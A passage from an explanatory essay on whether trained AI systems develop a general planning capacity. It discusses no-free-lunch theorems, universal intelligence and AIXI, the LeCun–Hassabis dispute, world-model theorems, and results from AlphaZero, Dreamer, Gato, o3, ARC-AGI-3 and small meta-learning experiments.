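- They turned tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, into images and trained convolutional networks on them. These networks are designed for photographs, and the tables had no spatial structure, but the networks still generalised well.
- They gave GPT-3 sequences of numbers produced by formulas of varying length. For example, the formula (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the formula grew longer, and larger versions of the model favoured simple sequences more strongly.
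- They generated sequences from copies of GPT-2 with random weights. Even before any training, these networks produced simple, repetitive sequences far more often than chance.

Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems have no direct relevance to building models for the real world. Their evidence is good support for the claim that one learning method can master many domains, but weaker support for the claim that the domains share structure a single network could reuse. Two datasets can both be compressible without sharing any particular regularity, as with a list of square numbers and a train timetable. The experiment with tables also tests the learning method, because each table had its own network.

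### An ideal learner for every computable environment

The most ambitious mathematical definition of a general agent goes well beyond yes-or-no labels. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, reviewed definitions of intelligence by psychologists and condensed them into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula for this is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

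The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, which can be any rule that turns the history of observations, rewards and actions into a next action.
- μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, in bits. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, 2^(−K(μ)).
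- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

The no-free-lunch theorems don't apply to the formula because it gives simple environments more weight. By this measure, Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is only one environment and a fairly complex one. Legg and Hutter point out that a very basic learner would score higher. It could keep a table of which action had earned the most reward after each observation, which would let it exploit some regularity in almost any environment.

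Agents that plan ahead score higher still. In one example, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a larger one. An agent that considers only its next reward never climbs, even though climbing and sliding earns 1/4 over the first two turns and resting twice earns only 1/32 + 1/64 = 3/64.

The choice of weights is open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions in many environments, but rejects the use of Occam's razor to justify the weights. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure complexity. Changing the language changes K by at most a constant, but a constant of 20 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

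AIXI, the ideal agent mentioned earlier, has the highest possible score. Before each action, it considers every computable environment that fits its history, weighted by simplicity, and every future that might follow. AIXI therefore has a general steering core by definition. It shows that a single procedure with unlimited computation could in principle steer well in a vast range of environments, but it is not evidence that training creates such a procedure.

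No one can build AIXI, because no program can compute K exactly. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that the measure is computable only in the limit, which makes it hard to turn into a practical test. A trained network has a fixed number of weights, limited computation per output, and training data from a tiny part of E. We cannot infer from theorems about AIXI which environments such a network will handle, or how.

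Like other average scores, even an exact value of Υ would not show how an agent achieved it. Legg and Hutter thought a person might score no higher than some machine learning algorithms, because much of the human brain processes input from the human senses.

### The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, a public quarrel broke out over the distinction between general and universal intelligence. The Decoder, in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, reported that LeCun, a Turing Prize winner, had said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist. He thinks people are highly specialised and only imagine that they are general. For example, he said people play chess badly because they don't have enough memory to search a large tree of moves.

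Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis granted that, under the no-free-lunch theorem, any finite system must specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he argued that, in theory, the architecture of a general system can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described human brains and AI foundation models as approximations of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer that can run any program. He also said it was amazing that people had invented chess at all.

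LeCun, Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv responded in February 2026 with *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They deny that people have either kind of intelligence. They argue that even if the brain is roughly equivalent to a Turing machine, its memory, time and attention are finite, so it can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. In their view, people feel that their intelligence is general because they can't perceive what they are unable to do. They give the example of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who represents the limit of human adaptation to the game. Writing a program that beats him is not particularly difficult.

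The two sides often talk past each other because some of their claims are about learning and others about competence:

| Claim | Who made it | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| People play chess badly | LeCun | Competence at one task |
| Even Carlsen, after a lifetime of chess, loses to ordinary programs | Goldfeder and colleagues | Learning, since it is about how far practice can take a person |
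| A general architecture can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data | Hassabis | Learning |
| People invented chess and the 747 | Hassabis | Competence, as evidence of a broad ability to learn |
| A finite brain can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems | Goldfeder and colleagues | Both |
| A system that folds proteins and laundry will probably not match a specialist at either | Goldfeder and colleagues | Competence under a fixed budget |

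Hassabis is right that a system can fail on most computable problems and still handle a very broad range of the problems people care about. His appeal to Turing machines is weaker, because even if a machine can run a program that performs a given task, it does not follow that any learning method would find that program. A laptop can run nearly any program that fits in its memory, but it learns nothing without software. Goldblum and colleagues also point out that transformers, the networks behind most language models, fall short of Turing machines even when they write out intermediate steps, because they can take in only a limited amount of text.

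Goldfeder and colleagues make too much of the no-free-lunch theorem. They restate it as the claim that a system dividing finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, but the theorem is not about dividing a limited resource. Their argument also assumes that energy spent on one task does nothing for the others, which is the question at issue.

Goldfeder and colleagues offer better evidence from practice. Training a network on several tasks together sometimes makes it worse at one of them, because the tasks share limited capacity or require conflicting changes to the same weights. Researchers call this negative transfer. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, made its large gains with an architecture and training designed for that one task. Goldfeder and colleagues accept Sutton's bitter lesson and expect developers to need less and less knowledge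 of proteins, but they still expect a system that concentrates on proteins to do better than one that does not.

Neither side's case settles whether a trained network has a steering core. An architecture that can learn anything might still learn everything as separate skills. Goldfeder and colleagues want specialised systems, but they favour world models, which predict the results of actions, for planning and for handling new tasks without training on them. A system built on their advice could therefore reuse the same model for many tasks.

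### When one planner is cheaper than many routines

The argument for a steering core relies on a budget too, and the earlier inequality gives the number of domains at which sharing begins to save capacity. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a shared planner takes up 1,000 units of a network's capacity, plus 20 units for each domain, and a separate routine takes up 100 units per domain. Sharing is then cheaper from 13 domains on:

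| Domains | Shared planner | Separate routines |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1,240 | 1,200 |
| 13 | 1,260 | 1,300 |
| 100 | 3,000 | 10,000 |

Gradient descent won't necessarily find the solution that uses less capacity, because the loss measures only errors. If the planner and the routines produce the same outputs, they have the same loss, however much capacity each uses. A network with 5,000 units available has room for 50 separate routines. Developers often add a penalty for large weights, but this only roughly approximates a penalty for using capacity.

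Gradient descent also changes a network in small steps. A crude chess routine lowers the loss on chess straight away, while a partly built planner may not lower the loss in any domain. Suppose a network already has 12 routines and begins training on a thirteenth domain. Another routine takes 100 units of capacity. A planner for the new domain alone takes 1,020, and it saves capacity only if it later replaces the old routines as well. If training always made the smallest addition, it would add a routine for the thirteenth domain and would still do so for the hundredth. Developers usually mix many domains from the start, which makes a planner more likely to develop, but small improvements may still not lead to one, even when it would use less capacity overall.

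The bias toward simplicity favours the planner. Goldblum and colleagues attribute networks' ability to generalise mainly to architecture. In a well-designed network, solutions that generalise take up more of the space of possible weights, so training is more likely to find one. When one network must learn many domains, a planner with a short supplement for each domain may be a shorter program than a long list of routines.

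But a short program can take a long time to run. A planner that searches through possible actions is a shorter program than a set of memorised routines, but it runs more slowly. A transformer does a bounded amount of computation for each input, and Goldblum and colleagues point out that this rules out many short algorithms that would generalise well. On some recursive problems, where the solution repeats the same step, transformers learn shortcuts that generalise poorly. Writing out intermediate steps lets a model do more computation and makes search more practical. Even so, a planner for arbitrary environments would need a great deal of computation, because even classical planning problems quickly become intractable in the worst case, as Goldfeder and colleagues note. The 1,000 units in the example would be enough only for a planner that worked on some restricted class of problems.

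Goldfeder and colleagues also cite networks that send each input to a specialised subset of their weights. They take this design as a sign that broad systems work best when they specialise internally. The design shows that dividing up the weights can be efficient, but such a network could still use the same planner for chess and for bargaining. Experiments that vary the number of training tasks are a better guide to when sharing across tasks emerges.

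### A theorem about competent agents

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, start from competence instead of learning. They asked whether an agent could pursue many different goals without having learned how its environment works. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks had proposed that it could, on the grounds that the world is its own best model. Richens and colleagues proved that it could not, under these assumptions:

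- The environment has a finite number of states, and the probabilities of moving between them never change. Every state is reachable from every other. The agent can see which state it is in and has at least two actions.
- A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice among several such sequences. Its depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.
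- The agent receives a goal and the history so far and responds with an action, without any randomness.
- For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best chance that any agent could have.

Let P be the probability that a certain action in one state leads to a certain other state. Anyone who can set the agent goals and see which actions it chooses can then calculate an estimate P̂ whose error satisfies

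|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For example, if P is 0.5 and the agent achieves at least half the best possible success rate on goals up to depth 101, the error is at most 0.1. At depth 10,001 it is at most 0.01.

The proof works by making the agent bet. Suppose a robot has a key that opens a stiff door with probability 0.7. An experimenter has it press one of two buttons before making ten attempts. If it presses the left button, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times, and if it presses the right button, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. A robot that plays well chooses whichever outcome is more likely. At k = 6 it presses the right button, which gives a 65% chance of success, and at k = 7 it presses the left one, which gives a 62% chance. From the switch at 7 out of 10, the experimenter estimates that the key works with probability 0.7.

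Richens and colleagues tested a version of this procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the last assumption. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents could handle deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and agents that see only part of the state. It also proves a version that requires competence at far fewer goals. For agents that act partly at random, the result requires δ to be below one half.

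The result does not hold for agents that care only about the immediate outcome of their next action. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can be optimal even if nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from its choices. An agent needs a world model only when its goals take several steps.

This result is much stronger than the "good regulator" theorem of 1970, which people often cite for the claim that anything able to control a system must contain a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that the "model" in that theorem can be a rule that takes the same action in every state. Their own theorem recovers the environment's actual behaviour.

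The theorem assumes a generally competent agent, one that already succeeds at a wide range of goals, and shows what information such an agent must have. It does not show that gradient descent, or any other learning method, would produce such an agent. If anything, it shows how demanding general competence is, because an agent cannot reliably reach distant goals in a domain whose workings it has been unable to learn.

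The theorem also does not establish that the agent has a single planner. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. For example, an enormous table listing the best action for every state, goal and stage of progress would meet all the theorem's assumptions. An experimenter could recover the world model from the table, but looking up an entry involves no planning.

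An agent could also pass with separate routines, such as one for a chess club, one for a workshop and one for a market in the same environment. If all the routines are good enough, the experimenter can recover the probabilities for each place from the routine used there. To choose between a goal at the club and a goal at the market, the agent would only need each routine to output its chance of success. In terms of Yudkowsky and Soares's two drivers, the theorem implies that an agent able to reach enough destinations has the information on Beth's map, but not that it plans its routes as she does. Researchers would need to study the inside of a trained network to find out whether it plans with its world model.

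## What general learning methods have produced so far

The first big successes of general learning methods were narrow systems, each trained for a single task. Networks that handle hundreds of tasks came later. By September 2026, a language model was completing unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions and in fewer moves than a typical person needs.

### One method, many systems

Chess programs still used Deep Blue's basic design two decades after its 1997 victory. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes this design using the example of Stockfish, which won the computer chess championship in 2016. Grandmasters devised features of a position that matter, such as pawn structure and king safety. Programmers weighted each feature, partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning, and the program scored a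 position by adding up the weighted features. It searched tens of millions of positions per second and used chess-specific rules to skip unpromising lines. The best programs for shogi (Japanese chess) had a similar design but many adaptations of their own.

DeepMind's AlphaZero replaced the handcrafted features with a neural network. For any board position, the network outputs a probability p(a) for each move a and an estimate v of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. A search then plays out many continuations in simulation. It favours moves that the network rates highly and that it has not yet tried often, and it ends with a revised set of probabilities π(a). AlphaZero plays against itself using this search. When a game ends with result z, gradient descent adjusts the weights w to reduce

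(z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a) + c‖w‖²

The term (z − v)² is small if the network predicted the result well. The sum rewards the network for initial move probabilities that match those produced by the search, and c‖w‖² penalizes large weights. Nothing in the loss is specific to one game.

AlphaGo Zero had trained in much the same way, but DeepMind fitted it more closely to Go. A rotated or reflected Go board obeys the same rules, so DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero on eight versions of each position. Chess and shogi lack these symmetries, and AlphaZero does not use them. It also uses the same settings in all three games, apart from a noise level that depends on the typical number of legal moves.

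AlphaZero overtook Stockfish at chess after four hours of training on thousands of specialised processors, and the champion program Elmo at shogi after less than two. The fully trained versions each played a 100-game match. The chess version won 28 games against Stockfish and drew the rest, the shogi version won 90 and lost 8 against Elmo, and the Go version won 60 against an AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. In chess, AlphaZero searched only about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, because its network directed the search to promising moves.

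Only AlphaZero's algorithm is general. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, with its own encoding of the board and the moves. *Learning to Play* (2026) still credits AlphaZero with being the first to show that a program can be both general and strong.

AlphaZero uses the same search in all three games, and only the rules and the network's evaluations change. The search is a planner, since it compares possible moves by their likely results. But programmers wrote it, as they had for AlphaGo Zero, the program that Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about, and training produced only the evaluations. AlphaZero therefore shows that one planner can serve several games if each game has its own trained evaluator, but not that training would discover such a planner.

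DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, extends the pattern to much more varied tasks, including playing Atari games and Minecraft, controlling simulated robots and navigating 3D mazes. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues reported in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) that a single configuration of the algorithm outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks. *Nature* published the work in 2025 as *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*.

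Dreamer trains three networks at once: a world model, a critic that estimates how much reward a situation will lead to, and an actor that chooses actions. The actor practises on sequences of about 15 steps that the world model generates. Rewards can be in single digits in one game and in the hundreds of thousands in another, so Dreamer compresses many large values with the function

symlog(x) = sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1)

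which turns 100 into about 4.6 and 100,000 into about 11.5. Devices like this let the same settings work in very different domains. The practice on generated sequences takes place only during training. When a trained agent plays, the actor picks each action directly, without looking ahead.

The best-known test was to find a diamond in Minecraft, which requires a sequence of 12 items. Hafner and colleagues used Dreamer to train ten agents from scratch, without human examples, and all ten found at least one diamond. None of the algorithms they compared with Dreamer found any. But by the end of training, Dreamer's agents obtained a diamond in only 0.4% of their attempts.

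These results seem to come from many agents trained with one algorithm, rather than from one versatile agent. Scientific American (2025) quoted Keyon Vafa, a computer scientist at Harvard, as saying the paper was about training "a single algorithm". Hafner and colleagues list 191 tasks in eight benchmarks, and they repeated most of their training runs five times. If each run on each task trained its own agent, as the set-up implies, they trained about 1,000 agents. The single configuration also had exceptions. The networks had 12 million weights for two sets of robot-control tasks and 200 million for the rest, and the amount of training per step of experience varied. Hafner and colleagues leave a single world model for all domains to future research.

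### One network, hundreds of tasks

DeepMind attempted a general system with Gato. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) distinguish between using one network architecture for many tasks and using one set of weights for all of them. Gato uses a single set of about 1.2 billion weights for 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, controlling simulated robots, captioning images, holding a simple conversation and stacking blocks with a real robot arm.

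Gato works much like a language model. Reed and colleagues converted text, images, button presses and joint movements into tokens, and trained the network to predict the next word or action. In control tasks, a demonstration at the start of the input indicates what to do. Gato learned these tasks by imitating recorded behavior from other agents, mostly specialists, that had been trained by reinforcement learning. It reached at least half of the expert's score on more than 450 of the 604 tasks.

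To test transfer, Reed and colleagues removed four tasks from the training data. They trained smaller versions of Gato on different mixtures of the remaining data and fine-tuned each one on a limited number of demonstrations of a removed task. The results varied widely:

| Removed task | Training on all the other data | Training on text and images only |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging a pole upright | Better than training on similar tasks alone | No benefit |
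| Assembly with a simulated robot | Slightly better than training on similar tasks alone | Worse than no prior training |
| Collecting apples in a 3D world | No better than training on similar tasks alone | Some benefit |
| Boxing on Atari | Worse than no prior training | Worse than no prior training |

Training on other data helped mostly when that data resembled the new task. Photographs helped with the 3D world, which looks fairly natural, while Atari boxing looks like almost nothing else in the data. The specialised-competences hypothesis predicts this pattern, though four tasks is a small sample. The pole task is a partial exception, because data from other domains helped there, and the experiment does not show what the network learned from that data.

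An experiment with the robot arm comes closer to steering. In all of Gato's earlier robot data, the arm put a red block on a blue one. Reed and colleagues then fine-tuned Gato on 500 demonstrations of putting blue on green, plus some simulated ones. Gato succeeded in 60% of attempts, while a network trained on the new task from scratch succeeded in 0.5%. Gato clearly reused something it had learned earlier, but skill at gripping and placing blocks would be enough to explain the result. Reed and colleagues also had to change Gato's weights to get the new behaviour, because it could take in only 1,024 tokens at a time, too few to learn a new task from demonstrations in its input.

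Gato's breadth also made it weaker at Atari games. Reed and colleagues trained a network of the same size on Atari alone, and it outscored the average human at 44 of 51 games, while Gato did so at 23. In the other seven games, the agents that the Atari-only network had learned from were also below human level. Reed and colleagues thought that a larger Gato might match the Atari-only network, but they had kept Gato small so that it could control a robot in real time.

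### General models against specialised ones

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares general and specialised language models in programming contests. The starting point was o1, a general model that OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to write out its reasoning before answering. On Codeforces, a contest site that rates its participants, o1 was rated 1,673, above 89% of competitors. GPT-4o, which had no such training, was rated 808.

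OpenAI then built a specialist, o1-ioi, for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. It gave o1 more reinforcement learning on programming and added a hand-designed procedure for choosing answers:

1. Divide each problem into its scored parts and generate 10,000 programs for each part.
2. Have the model write test inputs, and group together programs that give the same outputs.
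3. Rank the groups, using a learned score and penalties for failed tests.
4. Submit up to 50 programs, starting with the hardest parts.

The extra training raised the Codeforces rating to 1,807, and the full procedure raised it to 2,214. At the olympiad, o1-ioi scored 213 points, compared with an average of 156 for a random choice of 50 programs. A gold medal required about 360.

The later general model o3 had no such procedure. An early version had a Codeforces rating of 2,724, and another version scored 395.64 on the same olympiad problems, enough for gold. OpenAI still generated about 1,000 answers per problem, but simply submitted the 50 that had used the most computation. o3 also developed its own way of checking answers during training. Before submitting a fast program, it would often write a slow but simple one and compare their outputs.

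This was not a controlled test of general against specialised training, because OpenAI gave o3 more reinforcement learning than o1-ioi, and the version of o3 in the olympiad test had more recent data. Specialisation clearly helped o1, and OpenAI did not compare o3 with an equally well-trained model that had practised only programming. The results show that learned strategies can replace strategies that engineers write by hand, much as Sutton would expect. But a learned strategy can still be specific to one field. Comparing a fast program with a slow one, for example, would not help in a negotiation.

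Hand-built procedures remained useful for weaker models. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. Their procedure generated many programs, grouped them by behaviour and ranked the groups.

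General models have overtaken specialised systems at Chollet's ARC puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. By 2024, the best entry solved 53.5%, using networks that kept training during the test. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, appeared in 2025, and the winning team reached 24% using a small model and artificially generated puzzles. In July 2026, Anthropic's general model Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the original version and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

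However, a general model may win by also specialising in the task. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, believes recent models have trained on so many similar puzzles that they need little or no adaptation during the test. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. As evidence, the foundation cites Google's Gemini 3, which referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6, the standard ARC codes, although the test prompt contained neither the codes nor the benchmark's name.

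Training one agent on everything at once can also work worse than training specialists first. In *SEAgent* (2025), a method for training agents to use computer software, a generalist agent trained on all the programs together did worse than specialists trained on one program each. The researchers then trained one model to imitate the specialists' successful runs and trained it further on all the programs. This model outperformed both the first generalist and the specialists' combined results. One network could therefore hold all the skills, but it did not learn them well when it practised everything from the start.

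By autumn 2026, developers were presenting their general models as the leaders in many fields. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that a single model has the best results in software engineering, science, cybersecurity and computer use. General competence is less established in agents that act in varied physical or simulated worlds. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) still describes a single policy that performs well across diverse environments as an objective.

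### Steering in unfamiliar games

Most tests of general models use familiar kinds of task, so a high score may come from practice. The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to test whether a system can work out what to do in an unfamiliar setting. It consists of 135 small games, each played on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. A player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to explore, build a model of how the game works, infer the goal and plan how to reach it.

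The games rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry, gravity and other agents. They use no letters, numbers or cultural symbols. Each has at least six levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers used random play of up to a million steps to check that nobody could pass the later levels by luck.

The designers also tried to make each game different from the others. They treated two games as probably too similar if one program could solve both and still be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together. If each game needed a 1,000-line solution, a 1,000-line program that solved both would count against the pair, but a 1,200-line program would not, even though it would save 800 lines. The test excludes near-duplicates, but the games could still have a great deal in common.

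Scores depend on efficiency. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, the score for a completed level at the launch was

(human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

where the human figure came from the second-best of ten first-time players. An AI that needed 20 actions where this player needed 10 would get 25%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason at length without a penalty.

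People solved every game, but no frontier model reached 1% at launch. The best score was initially 0.37%, or 0.50% after the foundation revised the results in April. Task-specific help could raise scores greatly without producing a general skill. Using a hand-made harness (the software that connects a model to a test), Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

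Progress was then very fast. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, lists 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two very different results for the model that OpenAI released in September:

| Date | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
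| By July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface. The model can carry notes from one move to the next, but has to decide what to write down. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The 62.7% is therefore the figure to compare with other models' scores. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses.

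In July, OpenAI had already complained about the effect of memory. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes GPT-5.6 Sol completing all six levels of a game once it could keep its reasoning. No frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past that game's first level. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 38.3% overall with OpenAI's settings. That is almost five times the official 7.8%, so the "tripled" in OpenAI's title presumably refers to a different baseline. Chollet accepted such settings as fair if they were available to all users and had not been developed for the benchmark, but acknowledged that they made it harder to compare models on equal terms.

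The gap between Astra's two scores matters as much to the question of steering as the scores themselves. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% at its maximum reasoning effort and only 17.5% at low effort. With OpenAI's memory features, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, even with reasoning effort set to "none". The model was the same, so many of its failures in the Standard harness came from losing information between moves, not from an inability to plan. A general steering core would be expected to fail this way, but specialised skills would also suffer from losing memory.

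Astra's efficiency also fits the idea of a core. With the memory features and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize observed a "binary-like pattern", in which leading models that had understood a game generally played it about as efficiently as a person. It had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people, even in games they solved.

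### How the scores rose

Astra converts each game into a compact symbolic shorthand that it makes up as it plays. It uses this shorthand to note the positions of objects, the rules it has inferred and the steps of its current plan. One plan, for a game with adjustable coloured mechanisms, reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". In July, Opus 5 had similarly translated games into algebra and written its own equations for reflections.

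ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness that let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat and another for moving patrols. It used a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen. These programs were specialised planners for one game, but Astra wrote similar sets for other games. A model that can program can therefore do some of what a steering core would do.

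Both models may also have had relevant practice. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public and has not explained the model's gain. The Decoder suggests that the company could have trained it on similar puzzles, rewarding it for exploring, finding rules and correcting mistakes, which would not require access to the test games. Results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, give this some support. Opus 5 scored 43.4 there, about the same as two competing models, and its lead over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

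This fits the specialised-competences hypothesis better than Astra's results do. If a model knows the rules before it has tried anything, it has probably recognised the type of game. Ning considers the pattern consistent with training on that genre, but his tests cannot identify what data Anthropic used. A model could also do badly at one unfamiliar game because it failed to discover the rules, which would be little evidence of how well it plans once it knows them.

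*ARC-AGI-3* argues that, with such training, reasoning models can automate a domain if they know enough about it and there is an exact way to check their answers. The foundation concludes that AI reasoning is tied to knowledge of a domain, while human reasoning is not. That contrast seems too strong, since a person who knows no chemistry can't reason far about a chemical synthesis, and the low scores of March no longer support it. But a game with a clear winning condition is the kind of domain the paper describes. Developers can generate such games, check which attempts win and train on those, so even a score of 99.9% could reflect a great deal of practice on related games.

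ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress toward generalisation but does not claim that it shows human-level general intelligence. The games are deterministic and have fixed goals. They do not test whether planning that works on a coloured grid also works in a laboratory or a negotiation.

### Why breadth does not reveal the mechanism

Gato and the *SEAgent* generalist show how a broad system can come from narrow ones. Both are single networks that learned largely by imitating specialists. Their scores alone cannot establish whether training merged the specialists' skills or stored them separately. The *SEAgent* generalist outperformed its teachers, which suggests that its skills reinforced one another, but the improvement could be explained equally well by a shared planner or by better knowledge of how software usually works.

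Testing on more tasks would not remove the uncertainty. Suppose one system has a single planner that succeeds in 90% of games, and another has 100 separate routines, each of which succeeds in 90% of the games it covers. Both systems would average 90% on 100 types of game, and also on 1,000 types if the second had enough routines. A new type of game can distinguish the two systems only if none of the routines fits it, and nobody can be sure of that without knowing what the routines are.

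AlphaZero is one of the few systems where we know which parts are shared across tasks, because DeepMind's programmers designed its three versions to use the same search algorithm but separate evaluators. If they had instead written a different search algorithm for each game, and each had worked equally well, AlphaZero would have won and lost the same number of matches.

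## Small-model experiments on breadth of training

Large systems differ in too many ways to show what breadth of training adds. OpenAI's o3, for example, outperformed its specialised predecessor at programming, but it also had more reinforcement learning. Experimenters can avoid this problem by using small networks and artificial tasks. They keep the learning method fixed, change the number or variety of training tasks, and test each network on tasks they left out. Because they generate the tasks themselves, they also know exactly how a test task differs from the training tasks, which nobody knows for a language model trained on much of the web.

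### From memorising tasks to learning them

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, used this design to find out when in-context learning emerges. They made each task by scrambling MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Within each task, one random matrix mixed the pixels of every image and one random permutation swapped the labels, so every 3 might be labeled 7. A transformer saw a sequence of scrambled images with their labels and had to predict the label of the next image. In an unfamiliar task it could only guess at first, but the examples contained enough information to do better.

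Kirsch and colleagues trained separate transformers on different numbers of tasks and measured how much each one improved over a sequence. They found three kinds of behaviour:

- With few tasks, the transformer memorised them all. It did well on them from the first image, and further examples made no difference.
- With more tasks, it used the examples to recognise which training task it was facing. Its accuracy rose over the sequence, but only on tasks from training.
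- With at least 8,192 tasks and a large enough network, its accuracy also rose on new scramblings, and even on different collections of images.

Transformers trained only on scrambled digits classified 62% of clothing images correctly after 99 examples. A network trained on the same examples by gradient descent classified 51% correctly. On small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, the transformers reached only 19%, compared with 10% for guessing.

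Both sides of the debate over whether in-context learning is recognition or real learning may therefore be right, because the same training method produced one or the other depending on the number of tasks. The experiment also shows a shared mechanism replacing separate ones. Kirsch and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers that saw one image at a time. The number of tasks these could handle grew in proportion to their size, while the transformers eventually handled a seemingly unlimited number. As in the earlier comparison, memorising uses more capacity with every task, while a general procedure does not.

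Training on many tasks was not enough by itself. Some transformers made almost no progress in 50,000 training steps. Adding tasks prolonged this plateau, while larger batches of training data shortened it. The plateau disappeared when Kirsch and colleagues used the same labelling for part of every batch. The transformer first memorised that labelling, which was a step toward learning a method that worked across tasks.

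### A threshold in linear regression

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) chose a problem for which they could calculate the best possible predictions. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, w. A transformer sees up to 16 examples, each with an input x (also eight numbers) and an output y = w·x plus random noise. It predicts each output from the current input and the examples before it. They trained transformers on M different values of w and tested them on new values.

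They compared the transformers with two ideal strategies. The memorising strategy assumes that w is one of the M training values and averages those values, with more weight on the ones that fit the examples. The general strategy, ridge regression, assumes only that w comes from a normal distribution, and estimates it as

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Here the rows of X are the example inputs, y contains their outputs, σ² is the noise variance (0.25 in the main experiments) and I is the identity matrix.

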